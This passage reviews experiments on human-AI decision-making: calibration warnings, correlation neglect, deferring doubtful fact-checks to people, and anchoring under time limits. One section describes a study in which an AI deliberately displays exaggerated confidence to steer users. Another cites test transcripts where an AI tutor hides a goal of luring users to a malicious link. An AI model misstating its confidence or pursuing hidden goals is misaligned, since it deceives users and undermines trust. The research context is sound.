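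In the first experiment, 126 people received no information about the AI's calibration. In the second, another 126 read that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then did ten practice photographs with feedback before the 30 that counted.

| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Well-calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from advice, no warning | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
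| Gain in accuracy from advice, with warning and feedback | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7), no warning | 4.99 | 5.17 | 5.22 |
| Trust in the AI's predictions, with warning and feedback | 4.42 | 5.01 | 4.42 |

Without a warning, people lost about 40% of the benefit of the advice when the AI's stated confidence was on average 10 points too high or too low. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one described the problem correctly. With the warning and feedback, about three-quarters of each group did, but their accuracy hardly improved.

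When people knew that their AI was overconfident, their rate of switching to its wrong answers fell from 41% to 32%. Their rate of switching to its right answers also fell, from 27% to 20% of the cases in which the AI was right, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. The 27% and 20% figures appear to include cases in which the person already had the right answer, because accuracy in the well-calibrated group rose by more than accepting only 27% of the helpful advice could explain.

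The best response to learning that the AI was miscalibrated would have been to correct its stated confidence. The overconfident AI stated 80% confidence on average and the underconfident one 60%, but both were right 70% of the time. Instead, people lost trust in the AI's answers, even though these were as accurate as before. This was clearest with the underconfident AI, whose predictions people trusted less after learning that they were more accurate than its stated confidence implied, when they should have trusted them more.

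Li and colleagues suggest that people judged the AI as they would a colleague, who can seem arrogant when overconfident and unskilled when lacking confidence. The wording of the warnings may have contributed. They gave the direction of the error but not its size, and their examples used an invented gap of 20 points, twice the real one. Anyone who took the overconfidence example literally would have read 80% as 60%. A notice such as "when this system states 80%, it is right about 70% of the time" might work better, but the experiments didn't test one. Comparisons between the two experiments are weaker than those within each, because participants were randomly assigned only within an experiment.

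### The argument for exaggerating

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued that if people misuse accurate confidence, a system might help them more by displaying inaccurate confidence, and they tested this idea.

Suppose people follow advice only if its stated confidence exceeds their own by more than 10 points. Someone who feels 80% sure but is right 64% of the time will ignore an AI that is accurately 75% confident. If the AI displays 91% instead, they will follow it and their accuracy will rise to 75%, but the display will mislead them about how reliable the answer is. By the same reasoning, understating confidence can help when people rely on an AI too much.

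Vodrahalli and colleagues first collected several thousand responses on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated. Depending on the task, people changed their response after seeing it in 35% to 56% of cases. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict by how much. They then looked for the change to the stated confidence that would make people's final answers best, according to these networks. In terms of odds, the change has the form

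displayed odds = e^β × (original odds)^α

where α and β are the two numbers to be found and e is about 2.72. With α = 1 and β = 1, for instance, a confidence of 60% has odds of 1.5, which become 4.1, so the display shows 80%. A confidence of 80% becomes 92%. The recommended answer stays the same, and cases in which the AI is more confident still show higher numbers.

In the test, 50 new participants per task were randomly shown either the model's original confidence or an exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved participants' final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. With the American and British data combined, the improvement was significant (p = 0.009).

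These results depend on several conditions. The advice was generally more accurate than the people receiving it, no experts were making decisions in their own field, and nobody learned during the experiment which answers were right. The method also assumes that people's behaviour stays the same, so it doesn't account for people discovering the exaggeration and starting to discount it. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users, and write that the methods are "not currently suitable for practical use".

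The experiment with city photographs seems to contradict these findings, since an overconfident AI reduced the benefit of advice. Much of the difference may come from how accurate the AI was. In the painting task, people were right 64% of the time and the AI 90%. If their mistakes are independent, the AI is right in 84% of the cases where only one of them is, so persuading people to follow it more often is likely to improve their decisions. In the photograph experiment, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 70%, which lowers that figure to 56%.

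This can explain why exaggeration helped less with the photographs, but not why it did harm, because some extra switching should help slightly even at 56%. It did harm because people switched to wrong answers more often with the overconfident AI than with the well-calibrated one, but switched to right answers no more often. Perhaps people rejected some of the wrong answers when the AI's stated confidence was modest, and accepted them when it was 10 points higher.

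Fregosi and colleagues also present their results as a caution against exaggerating confidence, but their experiment is a weak test of that. Their misleading labels showed higher confidence for wrong answers than for right ones, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the answers in the same order of confidence.

Confidence alignment is a more serious objection to exaggerating an AI's stated confidence. If people's own confidence drifts towards the exaggerated number, they could become overconfident in later decisions they make alone. Exaggeration can raise accuracy in a short experiment with a strong AI, but nobody has shown that the benefit lasts, and relying on it would be risky where people also need to recognise their own limits.

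### Generative AI and confidence in oneself

Advice can also affect people's confidence even when it includes no probability. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan four events, such as a dinner party or a staff retreat. The AI's advice was a plan GPT-4 had written in advance. Before and after planning each event, participants rated from 1 to 7 their confidence in planning it and in the AI's information.

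In the first study, 200 people could ask for the plan, and they did for 81% of the events. Those who were less sure of themselves asked more often. People who declined gained more confidence in themselves, while people who accepted gained more confidence in the AI. But people chose for themselves whether to accept, so the advice may not have caused the difference.

The second study randomly assigned about half of its 300 participants to receive advice on the second and third events. Advice made no overall difference to self-confidence (p = 0.999). It only weakened the link between people's confidence before and after the task, with a slope of 0.68 instead of 0.79 (p = 0.042). People who started one standard deviation below average ended up about 0.11 standard deviations more confident than they would have been without advice, and people who started equally far above average ended up about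 0.11 less confident. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice causes self-confidence to rise, but the evidence for this is thin, and it is more accurate to say that advice brought people's confidence closer together.

The effect also did not last. On the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, people who had received advice were no more confident beforehand than the others. The change did persist in the income experiment, but people there had seen 40 explicit confidence levels instead of two written plans. The question about planning is also ambiguous when people answer it after receiving help, since they could be rating their own skill or the plan they had just submitted.

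People who saw the AI's advice had some reason to feel good about the plan. With advice, their plans covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% without it. But the advice also made people more likely to miss steps the AI had left out. The researchers had deliberately removed three important steps from the AI's plan, and people who saw it included 18% of these, compared with 25% for people who planned alone.

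Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, found a larger rise in confidence. In the experiment, 342 students at a Chinese university answered 24 questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of claims. One group worked alone. The other two gave a first answer, discussed the question with ChatGPT in up to three turns, and then gave a final answer. One of these two groups also had to give their own reason for their answer, say which part of ChatGPT's explanation was based on evidence, and name something that would make them reject its recommendation.

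| | Alone | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in confidence (points) | +1.5 | +8.9 | +5.6 |
| Final confidence | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Final accuracy | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |

ChatGPT was right about two-thirds of the time in both groups. Students who only used ChatGPT were 7.7 points more confident and 6.6 points more accurate than students working alone, so much of their extra confidence was justified on average. It was still a problem when they accepted a wrong answer. The reflection questions took about 18 extra seconds per task and appear to have helped students reject wrong recommendations without making them reject right ones.

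These results need checking, though, because some of the figures are incompatible. Ren reports that students who only used ChatGPT gave final answers that matched its recommendation 59% of the time. If they accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, then 21% of all their answers matched a wrong recommendation and 38% matched a right one. Even if they found the right answer every time they rejected a wrong recommendation, they would have been right only 51% of the time, not 72.4%. The figures for the reflection group have the same problem.

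### Good calibration by copying

A person who copies both an AI's answers and its confidence will seem as well calibrated as the AI, even if they have learned nothing about their own ability. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) found signs of this in two studies of income predictions.

In the first, 128 people made 20 predictions without AI and learned after each one whether they were right. Using a threshold of 5 to separate good calibration from bad, Cau and Spano classified 90.6% of them as overconfident and one person (0.8%) as underconfident. This matters for alignment because a highly confident AI will make most overconfident people worse calibrated unless they are already more confident than the AI.

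In the second study, 159 people did the same exercise and also learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then made 20 more predictions, either alone, with an AI in an answer-first procedure, or with AI help tailored to their calibration. Among people who continued alone, knowing their status improved neither accuracy nor calibration. Both kinds of AI help improved accuracy, but only the answer-first procedure improved calibration compared with no AI. Cau and Spano attributed this to people agreeing too much with the AI and adopting its confidence, rather than to better judgment of its advice.

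The researchers also measured two psychological traits. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, rated their own performance higher but were not more accurate. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence against one's own view and consider other opinions, were more accurate in the second set of predictions. They also agreed with the AI more and rejected less of its correct advice. Neither trait affected accuracy or calibration in the first study, which did not involve AI. Open-mindedness may therefore help people use good advice more than it helps them judge their own answers.

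## Combining what the person knows with what the model knows

People who copy an AI's answer add nothing to it. For the pair to do better than either alone, each has to contribute something the other lacks, such as separate evidence or skill at different kinds of cases.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, and both were equally likely at the start. A doctor is 70% sure of A, while an AI is 80% sure of B. If both are well calibrated and used independent evidence, the earlier formula for disagreements gives the odds of B:

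(0.8 / 0.2) / (0.7 / 0.3) = 4 / 2.33 = 1.71

That is a probability of about 63%, so B is still the better answer, but it is much less certain than the AI's estimate of 80%. If the doctor had also favoured B, the odds would have been 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, or a probability of about 90%.

This calculation doesn't always make the pair more accurate than the AI alone. If the doctor is always 70% sure and the AI always 80%, the pair gives the AI's answer whenever the two disagree, so it is right 80% of the time, just as the AI would be alone. Comparing the two answers still shows which cases to doubt, because the pair is right in 90% of the cases where the doctor and the AI agree and 63% of those where they don't.

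As in the earlier quiz example, combining the doctor's and the AI's answers improves accuracy only if their confidence carries separate information. Suppose each gets 90% right in one half of the cases and 60% in the other, and is more confident in the stronger half. Alone, each gets 75% right. If the doctor's strong cases are unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them is strong in three-quarters of cases, and using the more confident answer gets 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 = 82.5% right. If they are strong in the same cases, the pair still gets only 75% right.

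### Errors in common

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much the errors of people and image classifiers overlap. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same 4,800 images. Nobody saw anyone else's answers. A statistical model then combined the answers of a person and a network, two people, or two networks.

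The model also estimated the correlation between the two members' underlying scores for each possible answer. It was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. In this model, adding a second judge who is as good as the first multiplies the ability to tell the right answer from a wrong one by

√(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation. The table applies this to yes/no questions on which each judge alone is right 75% of the time.

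| Correlation | Multiplier | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 77% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.4 therefore already halves the gain, and one of 0.7 removes about three-quarters of it. It also follows that an AI can be a better partner for a person than a second person would be, even if the AI is somewhat less accurate. But Steyvers and colleagues found that this holds only in a fairly narrow band, where the person and the AI are about equally good. The band would be wider if their errors were unrelated, but it would still have limits. (Their test was stricter than complementary performance, because the mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks.)

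Accuracy also improved when the model took confidence into account. On the most distorted images, the mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the two answers, 68.6% when it also used the person's confidence, and 72.2% when it used the network's confidence as well. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models and likewise estimates the correlation from data.

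Those data are essential because calibration alone doesn't make it safe to combine two opinions. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that a fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities is reliable in every situation only if it essentially always defers to the same party. The rule can switch to another party only when that party is completely certain, because a calibrated party who is certain is always right.

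An invented example shows what can go wrong. A person is 70% sure in each of 100 cases and right in 70 of them. An AI is 80% sure in half of the cases and 60% sure in the other half, and is right exactly that often. In each case, the pair goes with the more confident answer.

| Correct answers | AI 80% sure (50 cases) | AI 60% sure (50 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Person | 50 | 20 | 70 |
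| Whoever is more confident | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The person and the AI are both perfectly calibrated, yet together they do worse than either would alone. The person's 70% confidence is accurate over all 100 cases, but given how sure the AI is, it is far too low for the first half and far too high for the second. Anyone with a record of past cases could see this and reverse the rule, but the two confidence levels alone aren't enough to show it.

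### Counting the same evidence twice

A person and an AI can make the same errors because they looked at the same evidence. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each 75% sure that a patient has a disease, and both rely only on the same blood test. If the doctor treats the AI's opinion as independent, she multiplies the two odds of 3 to 1 and gets 9 to 1, or 90%, although there is still only one test. If treatment is justified only above 85%, she now treats a patient who should have been left alone or tested again.

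Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses it to work out when advice should help. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for how badly the person uses the advice. If the penalty is larger than the value, people do better without the AI, even though its advice contains real information.

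An AI can improve a decision more than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 100, and a doctor and an AI each have separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 10. Either one's evidence alone raises the probability to only about 9%, too low to justify treatment, but together they raise it to about 50%. Even an excellent AI adds nothing if it uses only what the doctor already knows and the doctor uses that knowledge well.

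The results depend on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

| Overlap | What happens as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Advice helps from the start, and eventually the AI does better alone |
| Intermediate | Advice from a weak AI does harm, advice from a better one helps, and eventually the AI does better alone |
| High | Advice never gives the best result, which switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone |

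Amin and colleagues conclude that if people don't get better at using the AI's advice, the AI alone will always eventually outperform people who use it. This follows from their assumption that the AI keeps improving while people keep double-counting the information they share with it to the same degree. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) varies both people's awareness of this overlap and their trust in the AI. It again finds separate conditions under which advice helps, advice does harm, or the AI should decide alone.

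### How people update their beliefs

People do not seem to multiply odds. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked them for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could revise their answer. Each participant judged 160 faces.

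For comparison, here is what the odds rule implies when an AI that is right 80% of the time picks "over 21":

| Belief before the advice | Belief after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | +12 |
| 50% | 80% | +30 |
| 70% | 90% | +20 |
| 95% | 99% | +4 |

In the experiment, people who had been nearly certain the AI's answer was wrong changed their beliefs the most, whereas under this rule people who are unsure should change theirs the most. People who already leaned the AI's way hardly changed their beliefs. On average, an "over 21" verdict had no detectable effect once a person's own belief that the answer was "over 21" exceeded about 62%, and an "under 21" verdict had none once that belief was below about 31%. The pattern was the same whether or not Kovach and colleagues had told participants how accurate the AI was. It describes the average better than it describes individuals,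 because only 46.7% of participants showed such a cut-off.

People therefore seem not to become more confident when the model agrees with them, although independent agreement should raise their confidence from 70% to 90%. This doesn't change a yes/no answer, but it matters if the next step depends on how sure they are, for instance whether a doctor orders another test.

People who ignore agreement also avoid counting shared evidence twice, though that may not be why they ignore it. Kovach and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) in which radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight and also overlooked that it drew on the same evidence as their own judgment. The first mistake may happen to cancel part of the second.

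### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
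|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people performed better with AI than without it, but the pair performed worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was clear when people chose between set options (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair made a small gain that was not statistically significant (+0.19). Results varied so much that the average is a poor forecast for any particular system.

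Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but arithmetic explains part of the difference, because people start from their own answer. In the bird task, people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, so any good judgment about when to switch improved on the better of the two. In the review task, people had to give up their own answer very often just to match the AI. If the errors were independent, only the AI was right on about 33% of the reviews, and only the person was right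 on about 15%. Someone who accepted 80% of the helpful advice and resisted half of the harmful advice would get about 74% right. That is only just above the AI's 73%, even though they used the advice fairly well.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected whether the person and the AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on these features. But this result comes from comparing different experiments, and the average effect could be near zero because the features helped in some and did harm in others, as the maze and biography experiments suggest.

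In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found one such division in the same data. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which people learned after each case whether they had been right. When people had explanations and this feedback, the person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11).

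This makes sense if people need feedback to learn which explanations go with right answers. But the positive estimate rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so studies with feedback may differ in other ways from those without it. Berger and colleagues say that only experiments that vary feedback can settle the question.

People can also do well with AI that is better than they are. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while people alone got slightly more than a third right and the best AI on the team about three-quarters. The person could see two AIs' answers, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both. The teams seem to have succeeded mostly because people chose well between the AIs' answers, rather than because they knew the answer themselves.

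### Sending doubtful cases to people

In nearly all the systems in the meta-analysis, people received the AI's input and made every final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between people and the AI in advance. A fact-checking study that Google DeepMind published in October 2025 tried a simple division, in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest.

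The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. A majority vote of three specially trained fact-checkers served as the right answer. The AI, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

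The AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of ordinary raters 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote, which is still below the AI.) But in the 280 cases where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving those cases to the raters therefore produced

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30

more correct answers. Thirty out of 1,918 is 1.6 percentage points, which brings the total from 87.7% to 89.3%, better than either alone. The raters never saw the AI's answer, so they could neither copy its mistakes nor lose confidence in their own view. The researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably makes it look slightly larger than it would be on new ones.

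Next they tested whether the AI could help people with the cases it had handed over. They assigned separate groups of about 72 raters to work unaided or with one of nine kinds of help. Individual raters were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected (p = 0.023). No other kind of help improved accuracy significantly. The reason becomes clear when we separate the sentences the AI judged correctly from those it got wrong:

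| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Two sets of reasoning for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

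When the AI was wrong, showing its reasoning and verdicts roughly halved a rater's odds of being right. Showing a verdict and confidence level without reasoning also lowered those odds (p = 0.042). Of the displays, the full one helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The selection of cases made this worse, because people received these sentences when the AI was unsure, and its verdict was wrong in about 40% of them. A persuasive rationale is especially risky in such cases, for the reasons that apply to written explanations in general. A quotation from a website can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and it lets raters draw their own. In the odds calculation, this means raters gained evidence without adopting the AI's errors. Summaries for trauma teams, described in a later section,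 also give people information instead of a verdict.

In a further round, raters saw the search results and quotations, and their majority vote was correct on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful cases. This was about 67 more correct answers than the AI gave, and it raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the doubtful cases went to unaided raters.

Those two points can't be attributed to the quotations alone. The round was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones, so many of its raters had practised, while the 89.3% came from the first group of unaided raters. The fairer comparison is between separately assigned groups, where search results and quotations added 6 points to individual accuracy.

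In a third wave of experiments, unaided individual raters got 74.1% of the doubtful cases right, about as many as earlier raters had with the quotations. Search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.647), and the full display with confidence lowered it to 70.0% (p = 0.004). These results suggest that practice mattered a lot, although the better raters may instead have been more likely to return.

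After practice, raters no longer benefited from the help, but dividing the work between them and the AI was still useful. Sending doubtful cases to practised raters gave 90.3% overall without help and 90.5% with search results and quotations. This division works as long as people are better than the AI on the cases it marks as doubtful. The AI in this study dates from 2024, and a stronger model may leave fewer cases where people do better, or none.

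### When confidence doesn't show where people are needed

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same division with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, more than 420 people and 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. Rishub Jain, who led this project, had also worked on the DeepMind study.

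The results were much weaker. On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. The best division of the work between them reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions out of 952, and the study had almost no chance of detecting an effect that small.

Part of the reason is that people's errors overlapped with the AI's. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect division of the questions between them could not have improved on the AI's accuracy by more than 8.9 percentage points. The overlap may be partly artificial, because participants were allowed to use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Anyone who consulted a similar model would have tended to make similar mistakes.

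Finding the 8.9% was the larger problem. In the DeepMind study, the AI was noticeably less accurate when it was less confident. But in the transcripts with possible deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, which recalibration can't fix.

Yet people had the most to add in these tasks. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor sometimes had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link. People caught manipulation that the AI missed, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed. Assigning each kind of threat to whichever is better at spotting it might work where relying on confidence fails. But Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading the transcripts afterwards and have not tested such a rule.

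They also tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

| | No help | Top two answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 (p = 0.006) |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (p = 0.213) |

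Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the answers caused overreliance. But people's accuracy rose slightly when the AI was wrong, perhaps because the second suggestion was sometimes right, so the table doesn't show that the help made them worse in those cases. One significant result and one non-significant result also don't prove that the two effects differ. A rough comparison based on the reported confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.08.

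This result is milder than the DeepMind study's, where showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts clearly did harm. In both studies, the benefit came mainly from people accepting right answers, and seeing the AI's conclusions did little to help them catch its mistakes. Participants also tended to focus on the first suggestion and overlook the second, even when the second was right.

The other kind of help was to split each question into smaller ones. The AI answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI assembled the final answer. This seemed to help with questions that required several facts, though the numbers were small. On deception, every final answer was wrong. In one case, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The system split the transcript into ten questions about topics like weeds and ground cover.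 None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people who might have noticed had no chance to use what they knew.

### A fact the AI does not have

In the studies so far, people and AI mostly looked at the same material and differed in skill. In many jobs, the person also has information that the system never receives, such as how a patient looked or how a candidate behaved in an interview. This private information is one of the best reasons to leave the decision to a person. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use it after seeing the AI's reasoning.

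The 752 participants played hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions, then predicted whether each of 40 new candidates would be hired. For the first 20, they saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the last 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns from meeting someone. The AI, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

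The experiment used an answer-first procedure. Participants earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision and did not learn during the experiment which decisions were correct. One group saw only the recommendation, after a message saying that the AI was thinking. The second group also saw a brief version of the AI's reasoning, and the third saw an extensive version with three lines of reasoning instead of one.

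The odds calculation suits this task well because the researchers generated the outcomes with a formula in which each extra rating point multiplies the odds of being hired by a fixed amount. That amount is about 2.7 for education (e¹), 3.3 for experience (e^1.2) and 4.5 for personality fit (e^1.5). Suppose a candidate's education and experience would make a hire 70% likely with average personality fit. If the fit is one point below average, the odds fall from 2.33 to 2.33/4.5 = 0.52, and the probability falls to about 34%. A manager should then reject the candidate, even though the AI, which has only the education and experience ratings, would recommend hiring them.

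| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI without the extra fact | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI with the extra fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra fact | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

All three groups used the extra fact and agreed with the AI less once they had it. But agreement fell less among people who saw reasoning, and their accuracy improved significantly less than that of people who saw none (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and p = 0.002 for extensive). Shortening the reasoning made little difference to how often people agreed with the AI.

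Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasoning leads people to neglect what they know. A plausible explanation is that a fluent rationale is persuasive, as it was in the screening of proposals at MIT Solve. Participants had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and knew exactly what information the AI lacked, so neither anchoring nor ignorance of its inputs easily explains the result.

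The effect is modest, however. If the gains are in percentage points, the largest difference, 3.2 points, is about one decision in 30. People who saw extensive reasoning still kept more than four-fifths of the benefit of the extra fact. The comparison may also overstate the harm. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment, and Chen and colleagues report that seeing the reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good policy. Part of the smaller gain therefore reflects a better start rather than worse decisions later.

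The task was also synthetic. Participants were given an impression of a candidate as a number from 1 to 5 and trained on how it related to past hires. Real managers form their own impressions, which can be hard to put into words, and they might abandon such an impression more easily when the AI argues well for a different choice. But experienced managers may also trust their impressions more than these participants trusted a rating they had just been given. Real managers also often don't know which facts the AI has already considered, so they can leave out something it lacks or count something twice.

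## Time pressure and whether the advice comes first or second

People need time to use a fact that the AI lacks, check an explanation, or compare their own confidence with the AI's. A deadline could make them rely on AI advice more, because they have less time to find its mistakes, or less, because they have less time to reconsider their own answer. Which happens seems to depend partly on whether the person or the AI answers first.

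### How a deadline could strengthen an anchor

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring, which Collins (2025) describes in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*. Participants watched a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

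One explanation is that people start from the first number they see and adjust it until it seems plausible. Each adjustment takes effort, so they tend to stop too soon. Stopping early can be sensible if more thought would barely improve the answer, but a deadline makes people stop even when more thought would help.

Suppose an AI estimates a 90% chance that a patient needs surgery, while a doctor's first impression is 20%. With unlimited time to think, she would settle on 60%. Every 10 seconds of thought would halve the gap between her current estimate and 60%.

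| Time to think | Starting from the AI's answer | Starting from her own |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% |
| 10 seconds | 75% | 40% |
| 20 seconds | 68% | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 64% | 55% |

If she operates whenever the probability is above 50%, she would operate after 30 seconds whether she had started from the AI's answer or her own. With a limit of 10 seconds, she would operate only if she had started from the AI's.

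Anchoring therefore predicts that extra time will make people rely on the AI less if they see its advice first, and more if they give their own answer first. Whether either change improves the decision depends on whether the advice is right.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring by adding exponents to the odds calculation. With equal odds at the start, the odds that a person gives to the AI's answer are

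(odds from the person's own evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's advice)^β

If α and β are both 1, the person weighs everything correctly. Anchoring on the AI means β is above 1. Suppose the person's own evidence is 3 to 1 against the AI's answer and the advice is worth 2 to 1 in favour. The correct odds that the AI's answer is right are 2/3, or a probability of 40%, so the person should reject the advice. If β is 2, the odds become 4/3, or 57%, and the person accepts the advice.

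### More time after seeing the advice

Rastogi and colleagues tested the advice-first prediction with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as study hours and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. They first practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, and chose practice cases that matched this accuracy.

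Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each of the next 36 cases, which were grouped by time limit into blocks of nine. They couldn't move on early. In eight of the cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction to see whether people would notice. Participants rejected these predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

This fits the anchoring account, but the estimate is imprecise. Each participant saw only two reversed predictions per time limit, so there were 94 such decisions at each limit. The fitted line rises by about 1 percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Over 15 seconds, that interval corresponds to a rise of about 2 to 27 points.

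Extra time also made no difference in the other 28 cases, where people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time. The AI's overall accuracy of 58.3% implies that it was wrong in seven of these cases, so people must have accepted most of its genuine mistakes. (Collins thinks this rate of disagreement is so low that the chart may contain an error.) Rastogi and colleagues suggest that participants knew no more than the AI about these students. If so, extra time helps people reject wrong advice only when they know something that counts against it.

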